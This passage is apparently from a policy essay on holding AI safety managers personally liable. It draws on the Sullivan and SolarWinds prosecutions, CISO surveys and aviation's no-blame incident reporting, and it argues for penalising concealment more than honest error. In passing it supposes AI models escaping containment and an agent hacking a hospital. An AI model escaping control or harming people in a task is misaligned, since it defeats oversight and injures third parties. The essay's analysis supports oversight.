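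The charges against Sullivan concerned what he did after the breach. A security chief who suffered the same breach and told the FTC about it would have committed neither crime. Security chiefs still often cite the case as proof that they can be prosecuted over a breach.

Sullivan's lawyers argued that he had no personal duty to tell the FTC anything. The Ninth Circuit didn't need to decide whether silence alone would be a crime for someone without that duty, because Uber had a duty to disclose, and a person who willfully causes a company to break such a duty can be guilty. An AI executive who hid an incident could commit a crime in the same way, even if the law required only the company to report it. However, this obstruction offence requires a pending federal proceeding, so it would not cover hiding an incident from the EU's AI Office, or from anyone before an investigation starts.

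The case also suggests that removing the penalty for honest reporters would not be enough. Sullivan faced no obvious personal sanction for the breach but hid it anyway. Disclosing it would have meant telling the FTC that the security he had just testified about had failed again, which was probably reason enough. Prosecutors did not charge Travis Kalanick, the chief executive at the time, although Sullivan had told him that the hackers had signed.

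### SolarWinds and Timothy Brown

In 2020 it emerged that hackers linked by the American government to Russian intelligence had hidden malicious code in SolarWinds software updates, which up to 18,000 customers had installed. In October 2023 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) sued the company and its head of security, Timothy Brown, accusing them of misleading investors about how good its security was. The SEC also sought to bar Brown from serving as an officer or director of a public company.

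This case was also about statements, but much of the SEC's evidence came from internal messages and presentations in which staff had described weaknesses. American Banker's *SolarWinds and CISO cleared as SEC dismisses lawsuit* reports a fear in the industry that CISOs would stop documenting vulnerabilities. This is Arlen's problem applied to one person, because an honest memo becomes evidence of fraud if the public version was rosier. It is better to correct the public version than to stop writing memos, but a CISO doesn't always control what the company publishes.

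In July 2024 the judge dismissed most of the claims but kept those about a security statement on the company's website. A year later the parties told the court they had reached a settlement in principle. On 20 November 2025 the SEC permanently dropped the whole case. McGuireWoods' *SEC Voluntarily Dismisses Landmark Enforcement Action Against SolarWinds and Its CISO* (2025) notes that the filing did not explain what had changed. The SEC's *SolarWinds Corp. and Timothy G. Brown* (2025) describes the dismissal as discretionary and not necessarily a reflection of the agency's position on other cases.

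So no court ever decided whether Brown misled anybody, and other security chiefs learned little about what counts as misleading. But they saw that someone can face a case for two years and have it end without a finding. A manager deciding whether to write down a weakness may fear a case like that more than the fine.

### Did these cases put people off the job?

The available surveys come from companies that sell security products to the people they question, and such companies benefit from headlines about anxious CISOs.

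BlackFog's *Personal Liability Concerns Impact 70% of Cybersecurity Leaders* (2024) reports a survey of 400 security decision-makers at British and American companies. Of these, 70% said that stories of chief information security officers (CISOs) facing personal liability had worsened their opinion of the role, and 34% saw a no-win situation in which CISOs suffer at work for reporting failings and face prosecution for not reporting them. But only 15% thought the trend would deter IT professionals from becoming CISOs. That figure is the most relevant to recruitment, though respondents were guessing about other people's careers. It is more believable because BlackFog, which sells ransomware protection, had no interest in a reassuring result.

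In an international survey of CISOs by Proofpoint (2024), 72% said they would not join an organisation without directors' and officers' insurance, up from 61% a year earlier. Among British CISOs, that share fell from 78% to 67% (Proofpoint, 2024), and the share worried about personal liability fell from 79% to 61%. Splunk's *From Risk to Resilience in the AI Era* (2026), which surveyed 650 CISOs in nine countries, found that 78% were worried about personal liability in mid-2025, before the SEC dropped the SolarWinds case, up from 56% the year before.

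The surveys suggest that security chiefs mostly respond to personal liability by asking for better terms. Many have got them. In 2025, 65% told Proofpoint that their employers had taken steps to protect them, according to BetaNews' *Human risk and Gen AI-driven data loss top CISO concerns*. Bigger security budgets seem rarer. In the BlackFog survey, 41% said their board now took security more seriously, but only 10% said this had brought a bigger budget. This gives little support to the hope that candidates for a risky post will insist on the resources to do it well.

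Survey answers are weak evidence of what people do. A better test would compare how long CISO posts stayed vacant, and how much they paid, before and after Sullivan's conviction, using a similar post with less legal exposure as a control. Even that comparison could miss a change in who applies. Careful people may be the first to decline because they take the danger seriously, leaving a larger share of overconfident applicants who assume nothing will go wrong. Few people are qualified to run safety at a frontier developer, so losing even 15% of them could hurt recruitment.

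### How aviation protects honest mistakes

In December 1974 an airliner flew into a mountain in Virginia. Another airline's crew had narrowly avoided the same mistake weeks earlier, but the warning had not reached the crew that crashed. The United States set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System in 1976 to collect reports of such near misses. NASA runs it because pilots did not trust the Federal Aviation Administration, which can punish them, with reports of their own mistakes. NASA removes names from the reports and publishes the lessons from them.

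A pilot who reports within ten days can avoid a fine or a suspended licence even if the FAA later finds a violation. The violation must have been inadvertent, and the FAA must not have found another by the same pilot in the previous five years. This protection does not cover reports of accidents or crimes.

The EU adopted a similar approach, known as *just culture*, in a 2014 regulation. Aviation staff must report certain events within 72 hours. Authorities generally may not bring proceedings over an unintentional breach that they learned about only from the report, and employers may not punish the person who reported it. The protection doesn't cover willful misconduct or a serious failure of professional care when the risk was obvious, and national criminal law still applies.

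In 2001 Denmark began to protect people who reported aviation incidents and made it an offence not to report them. Peter Majgård Nørbjerg of the Danish air navigation service wrote that air traffic controllers had filed about 15 reports the year before and more than 900 in the first year of the new system. The number of incidents can't have risen sixtyfold in a year, so most must previously have gone unreported, though some of the extra reports were probably trivial. Because Denmark introduced the protection and the penalty together, it is impossible to say which one increased reporting.

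It is harder to show that the reports made flying safer. Fatal accidents have become much rarer since the 1970s, but aircraft, training and collision warnings all improved over the same period. Pilots also have a strong reason to be careful because they are on board, whereas an AI executive who takes a safety risk may earn millions from it and be far from any harm it causes.

### What an AI law could borrow

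The calculation for the containment manager suggests punishing concealment much more heavily than error, for example with a fine of $500,000 for hiding an escape and $100,000 for carelessly allowing one. To close the gap left by the Sullivan case, the concealment offence should cover anyone who knowingly hides a serious incident or causes the company not to report it, whether or not an investigation is under way.

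Managers who report an honest mistake should have their fines reduced, but by less the longer they wait. A manager who reports within 72 hours might owe nothing, one who waits a month might owe half the fine, and one who reports after the regulator has started asking might owe all of it. The company should get a discount but never full immunity, for the reasons Arlen and Kraakman give. If the company still pays something for every incident, it keeps a reason to prevent them, and the law can be more lenient toward the person who reported.

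The law could also bar the regulator from using a report as evidence against the manager who wrote it, while letting the regulator act on the reported danger and look for evidence elsewhere. In Europe, this protection would also make it easier to reconcile managers' right to silence with a duty to report their own failures.

Good-faith judgments need protection too. The reasonable-steps standard already provides some, and a law could add that a manager who recorded the evidence and their reasons before a decision is not liable merely because experts later disagree. A memo that describes a weakness should not by itself prove negligence, although ignoring it might. But a European law cannot guarantee these protections in the United States. A report to the AI Office could still be used in an American lawsuit by shareholders or victims, and the company's lawyers will consider that risk when they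 advise it.

### Could this protect reckless leaders?

In the earlier hypothetical case, the chief executive released a model despite a written warning, and an agent running on it then broke into a hospital's computers. Under a badly drafted law, the chief executive might escape all punishment by reporting the attack within a day. The exception for obvious risks should prevent this, since the warning made the risk obvious.

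Leaders who never asked about a problem are a harder case, because protection for honest mistakes favours people who did not know and so gives executives a reason to avoid finding out. *Corporate Liability, Risk Shifting, and the Paradox of Compliance* (Laufer, 1999) explains the development of corporate criminal law through shifts in liability between companies and their agents, and a reporting scheme could easily shift liability again. For example, the company could report that an engineer misconfigured the test environment. The engineer would keep their job and the regulator would close the case, without anyone asking who had set a deadline that left no time to check.

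Lawmakers can reduce this danger by protecting only the person who made the mistake and reported it. The engineer's report would then not protect the executive who set the deadline. The report should also count as notice to management, so that management could not honestly claim to be surprised by a second escape by the same route. But executives who get no protection from their engineers' reports have a reason to discourage them, and only the penalty for concealment gives them a reason not to.

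Granting immunity in exchange for incident reports would still let some reckless leaders escape sanctions. That may be worth accepting if it makes incidents much easier to detect. *Deterring Corporate Crime* (Arlen and Kornhauser, 2022) concludes that neither formal sanctions nor the law's power to shape norms deters misconduct unless governments detect it reliably. But there is little reason to grant immunity for reporting a decision to release a model, because the regulator would learn about it anyway.

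### Telling caution from paperwork

Managers who fear punishment may do more testing, or they may only produce more paperwork to protect themselves. Useful caution changes what happens to the model, such as when the company delays a release, fixes a problem or gives fewer customers access. Outsiders can easily confuse defensive paperwork with useful caution, because cautious teams also document their work.

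In *Do Doctors Practice Defensive Medicine?* (1996), the economists Daniel Kessler and Mark McClellan studied elderly American heart patients in states that had reduced doctors' liability. Hospital spending on these patients fell by 5% to 9% with no substantial effect on deaths or complications, which suggests that the lost care had protected doctors from liability more than it had protected patients.

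Nobody can repeat this for AI catastrophes, which are too rare to count, but a regulator could look at what companies do after an internal warning. If personal sanctions doubled the number of warnings and companies also delayed or modified more releases, managers were probably being careful. If releases went ahead as before despite the extra warnings, people probably wrote them to protect themselves. Outside evaluators could also check whether the extra tests find flaws that the old ones missed.

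A more direct test is to plant a harmless fault. With the board's consent, outside testers could leave a network connection open in a test environment, then record whether anybody noticed, how long it took and whether the news reached the risk committee. A developer that repeated this every few months would learn whether its staff report what they find, which it can't learn by counting memos.
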